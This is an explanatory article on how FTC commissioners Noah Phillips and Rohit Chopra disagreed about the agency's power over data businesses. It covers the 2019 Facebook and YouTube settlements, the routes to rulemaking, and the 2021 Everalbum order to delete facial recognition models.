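# Noah Phillips versus Rohit Chopra on algorithm deletion, data businesses and Federal Trade Commission rulemaking

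## The two commissioners and the powers they argued about

Noah Phillips, a Republican, and Rohit Chopra, a Democrat, served together on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive and anticompetitive business practices, from May 2018 to October 2021. They disagreed about how much power the agency's founding statute, which dates from 1914 and defines very little, gives it over businesses that run on personal data. The disagreement became public with the FTC's settlements with Facebook and YouTube in 2019. By 2021 they were arguing over whether the FTC may write general rules for such businesses or should leave that to Congress. Both voted for a 2021 order that made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models, though Chopra published a separate statement about it.

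### A commission of five

The FTC has five seats. The president nominates commissioners and the Senate confirms them for seven-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. The president also picks the chair, who runs the agency but has only one vote. Staff lawyers investigate and make recommendations, and the commissioners then vote on whether to bring a case, accept a settlement, issue an order or adopt a rule. Commissioners can publish a dissent, or a separate statement of their reasons if they vote with the majority. These statements are better evidence of what Phillips and Chopra thought than their votes, since a commissioner may vote for a settlement only because he prefers it to no settlement.

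While Phillips and Chopra were commissioners, the majority passed from Republicans, who held three seats under Chairman Joseph Simons in 2019, to Democrats, who held three under Lina Khan by July 2021. So in 2019 Phillips defended the agency's big settlements and Chopra dissented, and two years later their roles had reversed.

The commission no longer has members from both parties, at least for now. President Trump fired both Democratic commissioners in 2025, including Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, who was sworn in on the same day as Phillips and Chopra. The FTC Act allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the firing was lawful, as Michigan Public reported in *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The ruling overturned Humphrey's Executor, the 1935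 precedent that had protected commissioners from dismissal without cause. The only commissioners now are two Republicans. A third, Chris Mufarrige, was due before the Senate on 1 December 2026, according to Godoy (2026) in *Trump’s latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*. The limit on seats held by one party still stands, but it does not ensure that the other party has any.

### Two careers

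Phillips started at an investment bank, studied law at Stanford and worked as a litigator, first at Cravath, Swaine & Moore in New York and then at Steptoe & Johnson in Washington. From 2011 to 2018, before joining the FTC, he advised Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, on antitrust, constitutional law, consumer privacy and other issues, and became his chief counsel on the Judiciary Committee.

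Chopra came from consumer finance. He had degrees from Harvard and the Wharton School and had spent two years at the consultancy McKinsey before he joined the Treasury team that launched the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a regulator that Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. He stayed until 2015 as an assistant director and the bureau's first student loan ombudsman, advised the Secretary of Education in 2016, and then held fellowships at the Consumer Federation of America and the Roosevelt Institute. Chopra's work helping to build a regulator and Phillips's work for the legislature fit the positions they later took on who should make rules, though their careers are weak evidence of their reasons.

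Trump nominated both Phillips and Chopra. He chose Chopra, a Democrat, because three seats were going to Republicans and the party limit required the other two to go to people outside the party. The Senate confirmed Phillips, Chopra and Slaughter on 26 April 2018, and they took the oath together on 2 May. (The agency's biography page, the FTC's *Noah Joshua Phillips*, dates his service from the confirmation.) Phillips's term ran to September 2023, but Chopra's ran only to September 2019 (FTC, 2018). The Act lets a commissioner stay on until a successor arrives, and Chopra stayed two years past the end of his term.

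Chopra left the FTC on 12 October 2021 to become director of the CFPB. The Senate, which had confirmed him unanimously in 2018, approved him for the new post by 50 votes to 48, according to Ballotpedia's *Rohit Chopra*. He ran the bureau until February 2025. That December the Democratic Attorneys General Association hired him to lead a working group on consumer protection, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Blue State AGs Tap Rohit Chopra to Lead Consumer Protection Working Group* (2025). Since July 2026 he has been the first Secretary of California's Business and Consumer Services Agency, which oversees the state's financial regulator and dozens of licensing boards. In November 2026 he told a New York audience that licensing rules in fields such as medicine and banking still apply when a business uses AI. "There is no AI exception," he said, according to EconoTimes'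 *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026), which cited a Reuters report.

Phillips stayed at the FTC a year longer than Chopra, until 14 October 2022. He returned to Cravath as a partner that December and still advises companies there on antitrust, AI and data privacy.

Chopra left the FTC a year before Phillips, so the two never voted together on its most ambitious privacy proposal. The FTC opened that rulemaking in August 2022, ten months after Chopra's departure. It covered "commercial surveillance", the FTC's name for the business of collecting, analysing and profiting from information about people. Phillips opposed it, as Bloomberg Law recalled in *Former FTC Commissioner Phillips Joins Cravath in Washington* (2022), and left the FTC two months after it opened. Any claim about how Chopra would have voted is an inference from what he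 wrote earlier.

### Section 5 and its three prohibitions

Phillips and Chopra argued mostly about Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition, unfair acts or practices, and deceptive acts or practices. The first ban dates from 1914. Congress added the other two, which protect consumers directly, in 1938.

Congress chose the broad wording deliberately. A Senate committee reasoned in 1914 that if Congress wrote twenty unfair practices into the law, businesses could invent more. Heather (2021), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposes FTC competition rules, agrees that Congress intentionally left the violations undefined. So both camps accept that the words are open-ended but disagree about who may define them, and how. The Act exempts banks, common carriers and airlines, among others, but not social networks, video sites or app makers.

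Since 1994 the Act has required the FTC to show three things to prove that a practice is unfair. An FTC memo on its enforcement powers (2025) lists them: the practice causes or is likely to cause "substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A gym that keeps charging people's cards after they cancel might meet this test.

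The injury is substantial even if each person loses only forty dollars, because under the FTC's policy a small harm to a large number of people counts. Risks to health or safety also count. Emotional distress alone ordinarily does not, and neither does speculative harm.

The members could not have avoided the charge, because they cancelled as the contract required and learn of the charge only when it appears on a statement. They could have avoided it if the gym had offered a clear choice between two contracts and they had picked the worse one.

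The FTC must weigh a practice's harm against its benefits. Charging people who have left benefits only the gym. A plainly stated fee for leaving early is harder to condemn, since it may pay for lower monthly prices. The Act also lets the agency treat established public policy as evidence of unfairness, but not as the main reason for finding a practice unfair.

Every step of the test can be disputed when a free online service is funded by targeted advertising (advertising chosen for a person from data about that person). The user loses no money. The user could perhaps have read the privacy settings or gone elsewhere, though whether that is a realistic choice depends on the alternatives. The free service is also a benefit in itself.

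Deception is simpler to prove. An FTC policy statement defines it as a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's decision. The gym would be acting deceptively if it advertised "cancel any time" and then demanded a year's notice. The FTC would not have to weigh injury against benefits or show that the gym meant to mislead anyone. This makes a broken promise about data the natural basis for a privacy case. But such a case has limits, because a company that makes few promises and discloses much of what it does may collect the same data without deceiving anyone.

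"Unfair" has a different meaning in the ban on unfair methods of competition. That ban covers any conduct that violates the main antitrust statutes, the Sherman and Clayton Acts. There is an old dispute over how much further it goes, which the consumer-injury test does not settle.

### Consent orders and civil penalties

When the commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, they can vote to issue a complaint. The company may fight it before an administrative law judge, then before the commissioners, and then in a federal court of appeals. Or it may settle by signing a consent agreement, in which it admits no liability, accepts a binding order and gives up judicial review. The FTC takes public comment on the agreement, normally for thirty days, and then decides whether to make the order final. No court rules on whether the legal theory was sound or whether the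 agency had the power to impose the remedy, so the FTC can use a settlement to introduce a new remedy without showing that it could have won it in a contested case.

A company that breaks Section 5 for the first time usually pays no civil penalty, because the Act doesn't provide one for violating Section 5 alone. The FTC can order the company to stop, or ask a court for an injunction. It can sometimes recover consumers' losses, but after an administrative order it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. In April 2021, the Supreme Court closed a faster route to repayment through the federal courts when it held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the injunction provision, Section 13(b), does not authorise monetary awards.

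Penalties become available once a company violates a command more specific than Section 5's general wording. A company that violates a final FTC order is liable for each violation. So is one that breaks a Section 18 rule, a regulation defining a particular unfair or deceptive practice, if it knew or should have known that the rule forbade what it did. Some other statutes, including the one on children's online privacy, carry their own penalties. The FTC can also seek penalties from a company that actually knew the agency had condemned the same practice in a litigated case against someone else. A federal court imposes the penalty in all of these cases.

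This explains most of the difference in money between the data cases. Facebook was already under an FTC order, and YouTube was accused of breaking the children's privacy rule. Both paid penalties in their 2019 settlements. Neither was true of Everalbum, which paid nothing. According to his FTC biography, Chopra worked to reverse the agency's reliance on "no-money, no-fault settlements". One way to do that was to write more rules, since a company can face a penalty the first time it breaks a Section 18 rule.

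### Two routes to a general rule

Section 5 contains no power to write rules, although people loosely call any such effort "Section 5 rulemaking". The power has to come from elsewhere in the Act. Section 18, which Congress added in 1975, is the only general source of power to write rules on unfair or deceptive practices, and Section 6(g) is the only candidate for rules on unfair methods of competition.

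Section 18 is secure but slow. Most agencies publish a proposal, take comments and publish a final rule. Under Section 18 the FTC has to do a good deal more:

1. It publishes an advance notice that describes the problem and the options, invites comments, and sends the notice to the committees of Congress that oversee it.
2. Before it proposes a rule, it must have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent". Under *Sec. 57a* of the U.S. Code, that requires either earlier cease-and-desist orders against the practice or other information pointing to a widespread pattern.
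3. It publishes the proposed text with a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. The text must define the forbidden practices "with specificity".
4. It offers an informal hearing under a hearing officer, at which interested parties have limited rights to cross-examine.
5. It issues the final rule with findings on prevalence and economic effect, which opponents can challenge in a court of appeals.

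Section 6(g) has none of these procedural requirements. Most of Section 6 deals with investigations and reports, but subsection (g) lets the FTC classify corporations and make "rules and regulations for the purpose of carrying out" the Act. The two sides disagree about what those words allow. Supporters of competition rules read them literally. They argue that Section 5 is part of the Act, so a rule that defines an unfair method of competition carries out the Act. Opponents think the words cover only the agency's own procedures, and doubt that Congress would have put the power to regulate the whole economy in the same subsection as the power to classify corporations.

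The 1975 law left open whether the FTC could make rules on unfair methods of competition. It made Section 18 the exclusive route for rules on unfair or deceptive practices and, as the U.S. Code records, added a matching exception to Section 6(g). It also stated that the change did not affect "any authority" the FTC had to make rules on unfair methods of competition, which preserved that power if it existed. The FTC memo, revised in July 2025 under a Republican chairman, still lists rulemaking under Section 6(g) among the agency's antitrust powers, but this is a line in a summary chart that no court would treat as an argument.

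The consequences of breaking a rule also depend on which route the Commission used to make it. A company that breaks a Section 18 rule can face a civil penalty immediately. The Act's penalty provision for rules covers only rules on unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that broke a competition rule would normally face an order first, and a penalty only if it disobeyed that order.

### Votes and statements, 2019 to 2022

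- **24 July 2019:** The FTC announces its settlement with Facebook. Phillips votes for it, Chopra against.
- **4 September 2019:** The FTC announces its settlement with Google and YouTube. Phillips votes for it, Chopra against.
- **2020:** Chopra and Lina Khan, then a legal scholar, publish an essay in the *University of Chicago Law Review* arguing for competition rules under Section 6(g).
- **11 January 2021:** The FTC announces its settlement with Everalbum. Both vote for it, and Chopra publishes a separate statement.
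- **1 July 2021:** The FTC votes to streamline its own procedures for Section 18 rules. Chopra votes for the change, Phillips against.
- **11 August 2022:** The FTC opens its rulemaking on commercial surveillance. Phillips dissents; Chopra is by then at the CFPB.

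## Facebook and YouTube in 2019, and whether the business model was the problem

Facebook was already under an FTC order when the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018. In 2011 the agency had accused the company of promising users control over their information and then sharing it anyway. The consent order that settled those charges became final in August 2012. It barred Facebook from misrepresenting how it protected or shared personal data, and required it to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy choices. Facebook also had to run a privacy programme and have an outside assessor review it every two years.

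Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had acquired data on millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz app. Most of them had never taken the quiz, but Facebook let apps collect data about their users' friends.

### The Facebook settlement

The central charge was deception. According to the FTC, users who shared information only with friends were still exposing it to whatever apps those friends used, unless they found a separate settings page and opted out. Facebook removed a warning about this from its main privacy page four months after the 2012 order became final. In April 2014 it announced that it would stop giving developers friends' data, but it let existing apps continue for another year, and the FTC alleged that some sharing lasted until at least June 2018. The agency also alleged that Facebook misled tens of millions of people about whether facial recognition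 was switched on, and that it used phone numbers supplied for account security to target advertising.

Facebook agreed to pay a civil penalty of $5 billion, almost twenty times the largest previous privacy penalty anywhere, and to accept a new order lasting twenty years. The order also covers WhatsApp and Instagram. Under it, Facebook must:

- set up an independent privacy committee on its board;
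- appoint compliance officers whom only that committee can remove;
- have its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, certify compliance every quarter, with civil and criminal penalties for a false certificate;
- review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch, and document its decisions;
- submit to an assessor who gathers evidence independently and does not rely mainly on management's word.

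The settlement also directly prohibits Facebook from some practices, such as using security phone numbers for advertising. Phillips voted for it with Simons and Christine Wilson, the third Republican, while Chopra and Slaughter voted against it.

### Chopra's dissent

Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, called Facebook's business model "arguably the root cause" of the company's problems. He began with its revenue, which was $55.8 billion in 2018 and came mostly from targeted advertising. Advertisers pay more if Facebook can predict who will respond, and Facebook predicts better the more it knows about each person. So it profits from collecting more data and from keeping people on the site, where they produce more of it.

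Chopra's best evidence linking this general incentive to these particular violations came from internal documents cited in the FTC's complaint. Facebook let apps that spent more than a certain amount on advertising collect excessive data, and cut off apps that spent less. Chopra also pointed to the timing. Facebook went public in 2012 and had to persuade investors that it could make money on mobile phones. It needed app developers to do that, and they wanted data. Within months of the order, Facebook made the opt-out harder to find. Chopra cited studies suggesting that as many as 75 percent of users wanted tighter settings, so Facebook could have lost much of the data it offered developers if it had given users a clear choice.

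The spending threshold is direct evidence that money influenced how Facebook enforced its own rules. The other evidence is circumstantial, and none of it shows that targeted advertising has to lead to deception. But Chopra needed only the weaker claim that a company profiting from data has a reason to hide the opt-out and will still have that reason after paying a fine.

He thought the new order did almost nothing about this. Facebook must cut off developers who cannot justify the data they collect, but the order doesn't say what a good justification is. Facebook must also assess the risks of a new product, but the order sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. Chopra applied the wording to Facebook's plan to integrate Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram. The company could go ahead once it had recorded the integration as a risk, described how it would ask for consent, "if any", and explained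 how it meant to reduce the risk. He compared this to regulators telling carmakers to document the pros and cons of seatbelts and decide for themselves whether to install them, instead of ordering them to do so.

In a footnote, Chopra acknowledged that the limits on phone numbers, facial recognition and a few other practices were "meaningful", but he thought they addressed individual lapses and left data collection unchanged. Facebook's record under the 2012 order supported his view. That order had also relied on a privacy programme and an outside assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, and Facebook's violations took place while the firm was carrying out its assessments.

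Chopra's other main complaint was about the penalty. The majority cited no estimate of what Facebook had gained by breaking the order, so nobody could tell whether $5 billion exceeded those gains. When Google violated an FTC order in 2012, the agency estimated the gains at $4 million and obtained a $22.5 million penalty. Chopra believed that a rigorous analysis would put Facebook's gains well above $5 billion, but he published no calculation to support this. The legal maximum was also far higher than $5 billion. At $42,530 per violation, $5 billion covers about 118,000 violations, and the deception affected tens of millions of people. But a judge could have imposed far less than the maximum, since courts also weigh public injury, good faith and ability to pay.

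Chopra also objected to what Facebook got in return. The FTC gave up all claims that Facebook had violated the 2012 order, including claims it did not know about, and extended the release to officers and directors without having questioned Zuckerberg under oath. Facebook shareholders later sued, alleging that the company had structured the deal to shield Zuckerberg from personal liability. A Delaware court approved a $190 million settlement of that and other claims in April 2026, according to MLex's *Delaware court approves $190 million Facebook settlement with shareholders* (2026). The court did not decide whether the allegation was true.

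### The case for settling

Phillips, Simons and Wilson defended the deal in a joint statement, which the Benton Foundation's *The FTC Fines Facebook* (2019) quotes. They argued that a court would stop only the violations the FTC had proved and others like them. The FTC had not alleged that Facebook's board structure was illegal, and could not have, so a judge was unlikely to order a new privacy committee, though Facebook could agree to one. A lawsuit would also have taken years, with no new protection for users in the meantime.

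The three commissioners thought Congress should decide how much data Facebook could collect and sell advertising against. "The FTC does not have the authority to regulate by fiat," they wrote. Phillips made the same point himself, saying that there was no national privacy law and that the outcome might have been different if Facebook had broken one.

Chopra conceded in a footnote that "litigation invites uncertainty about what a court would award", but he replied that Facebook faced uncertainty too. He thought the FTC should have finished its investigation and opened with a much stronger demand. If Facebook had refused, he would have used the FTC's own procedure for reopening a final order to add bans on collecting data. He would also have supported going to court for penalties and the company's unlawful gains.

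Later events have helped and hurt both sides. Chopra was relying on Section 13(b) to recover the gains, and the Supreme Court closed that route in 2021, when a lawsuit filed in 2019 could easily have still been running. But New Mexico refused to settle its own Cambridge Analytica case when 48 other states did, and a jury found that the company, by then called Meta, had violated state consumer law more than 43 million times. In October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay the small state $25 billion (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*, 2026), five times the FTC's penalty.

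Meta is appealing. It had argued that the state proved no harm and that the right figure was between $345 million and $3.45 billion, according to Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues*. A state verdict is only a rough guide to what a federal judge would have done under a different statute, but this one makes the majority's confidence about money look too strong. Their warning about delay looks better, since the judgment came seven years after the FTC settled and Meta's appeal could still overturn it.

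### YouTube

Six weeks after the Facebook announcement, the FTC settled a children's privacy case with Google and its subsidiary YouTube. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires services directed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information. The FTC and New York's attorney general alleged that YouTube used cookies to track people watching children's channels and showed them targeted advertising, without asking parents. YouTube had told toy companies how popular it was with children. Google paid $170 million, of which $136 million went to the FTC, and YouTube agreed to have channel owners identify videos made for children.

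The vote was again 3–2, with the same commissioners on each side. Chopra wrote in his dissent that the FTC was repeating its mistakes with Facebook by holding no individual accountable, leaving the company's financial incentives unchanged and setting a fine that let Google keep a profit. Phillips supported the settlement and wrote separately about civil penalties, on which he wanted clearer guidance from Congress.

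The YouTube case was legally easier than Facebook's because Congress had already limited the collection of children's data. YouTube could be liable even if it had kept every promise it made to viewers. No equivalent federal law covered adults on Facebook, a gap Phillips had complained about. He and Chopra therefore had less to argue about over the FTC's authority in the YouTube case, and they disagreed mostly about whether the remedy was severe enough.

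### What people pay for a free service

Phillips gave his fullest account of data businesses in 2022. At an online event early that year, he objected to the phrase "surveillance advertising", calling it a pejorative for "the same business conduct" that people used to call "targeted advertising", according to AdExchanger's *FTC Commissioner Noah Phillips Addresses Surveillance Advertising*. He added that anything the FTC bans "actually has to be illegal", so the agency must show that it is unfair or deceptive. He thought this was hard to do for many of the newer privacy concerns.

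In *How (Not) to Regulate Technology*, a speech he gave eight days before leaving the FTC, Phillips (2022) described the harm a restriction might do. Instagram and Gmail are free because their owners sell advertising, and some users presumably want them to stay free. Businesses buy targeted ads to find customers. When Apple made it harder for apps to track iPhone users, Meta and Snap reported large losses of revenue. Phillips inferred that fewer businesses were investing in advertising, which goes further than the evidence. The losses show that tracking is worth a great deal to the platforms, but not how much advertisers or users lost when it became harder.

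Chopra rejected the description of Google and Facebook as "free", because people pay for them with data. In *Written Testimony of FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2019) told a House antitrust subcommittee that someone who trades in a station wagon for a used SUV would never say that they got the SUV for free. When a platform changes its terms to collect more data, it has in effect raised its price. Chopra suggested that the right price might be negative, meaning that the companies should pay their users.

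Phillips and Chopra agreed that advertising funds the service but disagreed about whether users were getting a fair bargain. Chopra thought they were not, because they couldn't see what they were giving up, couldn't negotiate and had nowhere else to go. He blamed this partly on weak competition. Facebook launched in 2004 as a more private rival to MySpace, and Chopra, one of its first users, doubted that a newcomer could do the same in 2019.

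Phillips doubted that more competition would bring more privacy. TikTok was the most downloaded app in the world and appeared to offer less privacy than Meta or YouTube, so it was evidently competing on something else. He also thought the two goals often conflict. If Apple or Google stops outside developers from getting data about its customers, they may have more privacy, but the developers find it harder to compete. Phillips had been making this argument since at least January 2020. He thought markets produced privacy harms as a by-product, and that only privacy law could fix those harms. Chopra didn't think competition was enough either. He told the subcommittee that it "cannot solve all problems" and called for outright bans where feasible.

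In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC in its monopoly case against Meta, Facebook's parent company, finding that Meta competes with YouTube and TikTok. The agency said it would appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). If the ruling stands, it will be hard to blame Meta's present data practices on monopoly alone. The ruling is weaker evidence about the years from 2012 to 2018, when the violations took place and TikTok was barely known in the United States.

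### Targeted advertising under the unfairness test

Neither man went through the unfairness test step by step for targeted advertising, but what they said about it suggests where they would part.

Injury is the hardest step for Chopra. In his Facebook dissent, he listed harms including manipulation, discrimination and damage to democracy. An ad system that hides job openings from older people causes a concrete injury. Political division is harder to fit into a test about substantial injury to consumers, and Chopra's description of the harm as "immeasurable" would not help a lawyer weighing it against benefits. Exchanging data for a service isn't an injury in itself, any more than buying a cinema ticket is. It starts to look like one if the company takes more data than users knew about, or changes the terms once they have years of photos and contacts on the site.

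Chopra's argument is stronger on whether people can avoid the injury. He cited the journalist Kashmir Hill, who tried to block five big technology companies from her life and found that Amazon alone controlled 23 million internet addresses. Blocking them kept her off some government websites. Phillips could cite the millions of people who chose TikTok although it seemed to offer less privacy, but their choice doesn't show that they understood what it collected, and Phillips himself thought they should care more.

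The benefits seem at first to favour Phillips because the service is free, but if targeting were banned, platforms could still sell contextual ads, which are matched to the content on the page rather than to the reader. The benefit of targeting is therefore only what it adds over contextual ads, such as better-funded services and cheaper ways for small firms to reach customers. Neither man put a number on this benefit, and the lack of one would hurt the FTC in court because it has to prove its case.

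However, Chopra could justify his vote on Facebook without winning this argument. He wanted limits on one company that had broken an order, and imposing them would not have required a finding that targeted advertising is unfair everywhere. For the rest of the industry, he asked policymakers to consider a moratorium on targeted advertising by dominant platforms.

### The Facebook order since 2020

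Judge Timothy Kelly of the federal district court in Washington approved the settlement in April 2020. In May 2023, when Democrats ran the FTC and both Chopra and Phillips had left, the agency proposed tightening it. The new terms would bar Meta from making money from the data of anyone under 18, even after they became adults. Meta would also have to stop launching new or modified products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no material gaps. Chopra had found this kind of limit missing in 2019, and the FTC was using the procedure he had recommended.

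The agency said that the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Meta's programme. It also alleged that some app developers had kept access to data they should have lost, and that flaws in Messenger Kids, a chat app for children, had let children talk to people their parents had not approved. Most of the alleged conduct came before the 2020 order took effect, so it is weak evidence that the order failed. The assessor's findings are more relevant, but they can support either side. They show the new layers of oversight catching some problems, as Phillips's majority had promised, but the fact that problems remained is consistent with Chopra's prediction that the paperwork would not change the company.

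All three sitting commissioners voted for the proposal, but one of them, the Democrat Alvaro Bedoya, questioned whether the ban on using minors' data was closely enough related to the earlier violations or the 2020 order, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*. The majority had similarly argued in 2019 that a remedy has to follow from what the FTC can prove.

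Meta argued that only the court could change a settlement the court had approved. Kelly ruled in 2023 that he had no jurisdiction over the FTC's order, which was merely attached to his judgment. In March 2024 another judge, Randolph Moss, refused to halt the FTC's proceeding while Meta challenged its constitutionality. He called the company's claim of irreparable harm "exceedingly weak", the Insurance Journal (2024) reported. The FTC decided in January 2025 that it had the power to modify the order. Andrew Ferguson, the Republican about to become chairman, agreed, according to Swift's *US FTC says it has authority to modify Meta 2020 privacy settlement* (2025).

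In May 2025 an appeals court reversed Kelly's decision, holding that he did have jurisdiction over the settlement, and sent the case back to him to consider Meta's arguments (MediaPost, *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*). The Trump administration has continued to oppose Meta's challenge, and in April 2026 its lawyers told the court that Meta had signed the settlement knowing that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt*, 2026). In November Meta's lawyer was still arguing before a federal judge in Washington that the judge's court had exclusive jurisdiction (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

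The FTC has therefore spent more than three years on the route Chopra preferred, and Meta is still contesting the agency's right to take it. That supports the majority's warning about delay, but Meta can make its main argument only because the 2019 settlement went through a federal court. The 2012 order was purely an FTC order, so Meta could not have made the same objection if the agency had reopened it in 2019, as Chopra suggested.

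## Everalbum in 2021 and the order to delete facial recognition models

The 2019 settlements let Facebook and YouTube keep whatever software they had built from users' data. But in January 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a California company that made a photo storage app called Ever, to destroy facial recognition models it had trained on its users' photos. Lawyers call this remedy model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement.

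### The Ever app and Paravision

Everalbum launched Ever in 2015. In February 2017 it added a feature called Friends, which grouped photos by the faces in them and let users tag people by name. Everalbum turned on facial recognition by default for all mobile app users.

Everalbum told users on a Help page that by turning on face recognition they were letting the company use the faces in their photos, according to the law firm Cooley. The FTC took this as a promise not to use those faces until a user turned the feature on. The FTC alleged that Everalbum made this promise from July 2018 to April 2019, but that during those months only users in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the European Union, which had laws on biometric data, could choose whether to use the feature. For everyone else it was on and could not be turned off. Everalbum also promised to delete the photos and videos of people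 who deactivated their accounts, but according to the FTC it deleted none of them until at least October 2019.

Friends first ran on publicly available software, but Everalbum soon began developing its own. Between September 2017 and August 2019, it extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to make four new training datasets. Everalbum used the technology it developed from one of these datasets in both the Ever app and the products it sold to businesses, first as Ever AI and then as Paravision. Those customers never received the photos. In 2019, NBC News exposed Everalbum's use of the photos and reported that the company was marketing the technology to police and military clients, according to JOLT Digest's *Everalbum, Inc* (2021).

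The FTC's complaint had two counts of deception, one about the facial recognition setting and the other about the deactivated accounts. Neither count alleged that training models on users' photos was itself illegal. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*.

### What Everalbum had to delete

A facial recognition model learns from many photos, adjusting its internal numbers until it can tell whether two pictures show the same person. After that it works without the photos, so if the FTC had ordered Everalbum to delete only the photos, Paravision's products would have worked as well as before.

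The order therefore covered three things:

- the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts;
- "face embeddings", the numerical descriptions of faces that the software compares, if they came from users who had not expressly consented;
- any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever users, which the order called "Affected Work Product".

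Everalbum had ninety days to destroy the models, according to Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024).

The words "in part" made the order very broad. Everalbum would have to delete a model trained on ten million public images and a single Ever user's face. This would be true even if the user had consented, because the definition that Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) quote, unlike the one for embeddings, does not exempt people who agreed. The order also covered work that predated the main deception, since Everalbum started making its training datasets ten months before the promise about facial recognition that the FTC called false. In a contested case, the company could have argued that the remedy went further than the charges.

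The FTC had used similar words once before, in its 2019 final order against Cambridge Analytica. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* recounts that the order required the firm to destroy "any algorithms or equations" that originated "in whole or in part" from the data it had taken from Facebook users. But Cambridge Analytica had already shut down, while Everalbum was still selling its technology.

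### Chopra's "course correction"

Chopra (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, welcomed the requirement that Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He wrote that commissioners had previously voted to let companies keep technologies that "derive much of their value from ill-gotten data", citing the 2019 Facebook and YouTube settlements. He called the new order "an important course correction". His criticism also applied to Phillips, who had voted for both of the earlier settlements.

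Slaughter, who became acting chair that month, explained the reasoning more fully in a February speech, which Columbia Law School's blog published as *Acting FTC Chair Slaughter Speaks on Protecting Privacy and Data Security*. When a company markets a paid product deceptively, the FTC routinely seeks disgorgement, which makes the company give up what it gained. Slaughter wanted to apply the same principle to companies that take data unlawfully, so that they would lose both the data and the algorithms they made from it. This argument is persuasive if a model owes most of its value to that data, but less so if the data contributed very little, a case Slaughter did not address in the speech.

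Chopra also wanted the models gone because he considered facial recognition "fundamentally flawed" and thought it reinforced harmful biases. He supported moratoria or other severe restrictions, and until those came, he wanted the FTC to take the technology away from companies that had built it unlawfully. Slaughter cited evidence that such systems are less accurate for people who are not white, and that police had wrongly arrested at least three Black men after false matches. However, the FTC had not accused Everalbum of selling an inaccurate or biased product. The order did not bring a moratorium any closer, since Paravision could train a new model on photos it was allowed to use and sell it to the same customers.

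Chopra also called it "unfortunate" that Everalbum paid no penalty, which he blamed on the FTC's failure to write a Section 18 rule on data abuses. Everalbum had taken greater care with users in three states, and he cited this as a reason for Congress not to override state privacy laws.

### How Phillips voted

The FTC accepted the settlement by 5 votes to 0, and Chopra was the only commissioner to write separately. In May 2021, after receiving two public comments, the FTC made the order final by 4 votes to 0, as Simons had left. Phillips therefore approved the deletion of Everalbum's models twice without publishing his reasons.

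He did so again in the case of WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. They had marketed a weight loss app to children as young as eight and collected their data without parents' permission. Under a settlement that a court approved in March 2022, they paid a $1.5 million penalty and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. The order again used the term "Affected Work Product", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022). The FTC reported that it voted 5–0 to refer the case to the Justice Department. The agency had only four members in March 2022 because Chopra's seat was empty, so the five votes must have included one he cast before leaving.

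Phillips's defence of the Facebook settlement may explain these votes. He and his colleagues had argued that a company can agree to terms that a court would probably not impose. On that view, he could vote for model deletion in a settlement without believing that the FTC could get it at trial. This is an inference, since he did not give this reason himself.

Phillips came closest to discussing the remedy at the online event in early 2022 where he objected to the phrase "surveillance advertising". AdExchanger quoted him as describing a "trend of rhetoric" that the FTC should make companies get rid of algorithms they use with "ill-gotten data". He did not say whether he disagreed, although the word "rhetoric" suggests he did. He also said, "Creativity is good for art; I'm not sold on creativity in law enforcement." A year earlier, Slaughter had praised the Everalbum remedy and, in the same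 speech, encouraged her staff to be "innovative and creative". But Phillips was talking about new theories of what counts as unfair, whereas Everalbum was an ordinary deception case with an unusual remedy.

### Taking gains after *AMG*

Phillips said much more about taking money from companies. He counted about eight appeals courts that had let the FTC recover money under Section 13(b), its injunction provision, before the Seventh Circuit refused. The Supreme Court then unanimously ended the practice in *AMG*, a 2021 case about a payday lender. Phillips called the decision "very reasonable" but wanted Congress to restore some of the agency's power to recover money.

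He described what that power should look like in a March 2022 interview with Alden Abbott, the FTC's former general counsel. The Mercatus Center's *Antitrust Competition and its Intersection with Privacy Data Protection* reproduces the interview. He wanted "a remedy built around consumer harm" and thought disgorgement could take too little or too much. A fraudster who takes $100,000 from his victims and spends half of it on advertising has gained only $50,000, so taking his gains would leave the victims short. If consumers lost little or nothing, taking the gains does more than compensate them and works as a penalty.

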